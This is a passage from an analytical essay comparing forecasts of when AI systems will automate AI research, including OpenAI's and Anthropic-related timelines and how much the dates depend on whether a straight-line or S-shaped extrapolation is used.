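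Clark's argument is weakest where it moves from benchmarks to a whole research programme. A system that does 95% of the tasks may still depend on people for the remaining 5%, and the benchmarks give little information about how hard those are. Clark doesn't derive the 60% from a model, so it is best read as an informed insider's judgement.

OpenAI's schedule is slightly faster. In September 2026, the company said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can, under human direction, do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that around the time of the September announcement, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

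Some forecasts are even shorter. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's Index Does Not Test Whether AI Will Beat Researchers* (2026) reports that an unnamed contact at Anthropic told Dwarkesh Patel, without giving evidence, that AI systems would surpass human researchers within nine months. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's automation data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

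Such extrapolations depend heavily on the choice of curve. A straight line from 1% in February to 26% in August reaches 50% in February 2027. An S-shaped curve through the same points, in which the ratio of AI-led to other work grows by the same percentage each month, reaches 50% in October 2026. Neither curve accounts for whether the remaining tasks are harder to automate than the first ones.

All of these dates are for AI research, which is done on computers and which AI companies have the strongest reason to automate. A system that could build its own successor might still do worse than people in many other occupations, such as hostage negotiation.
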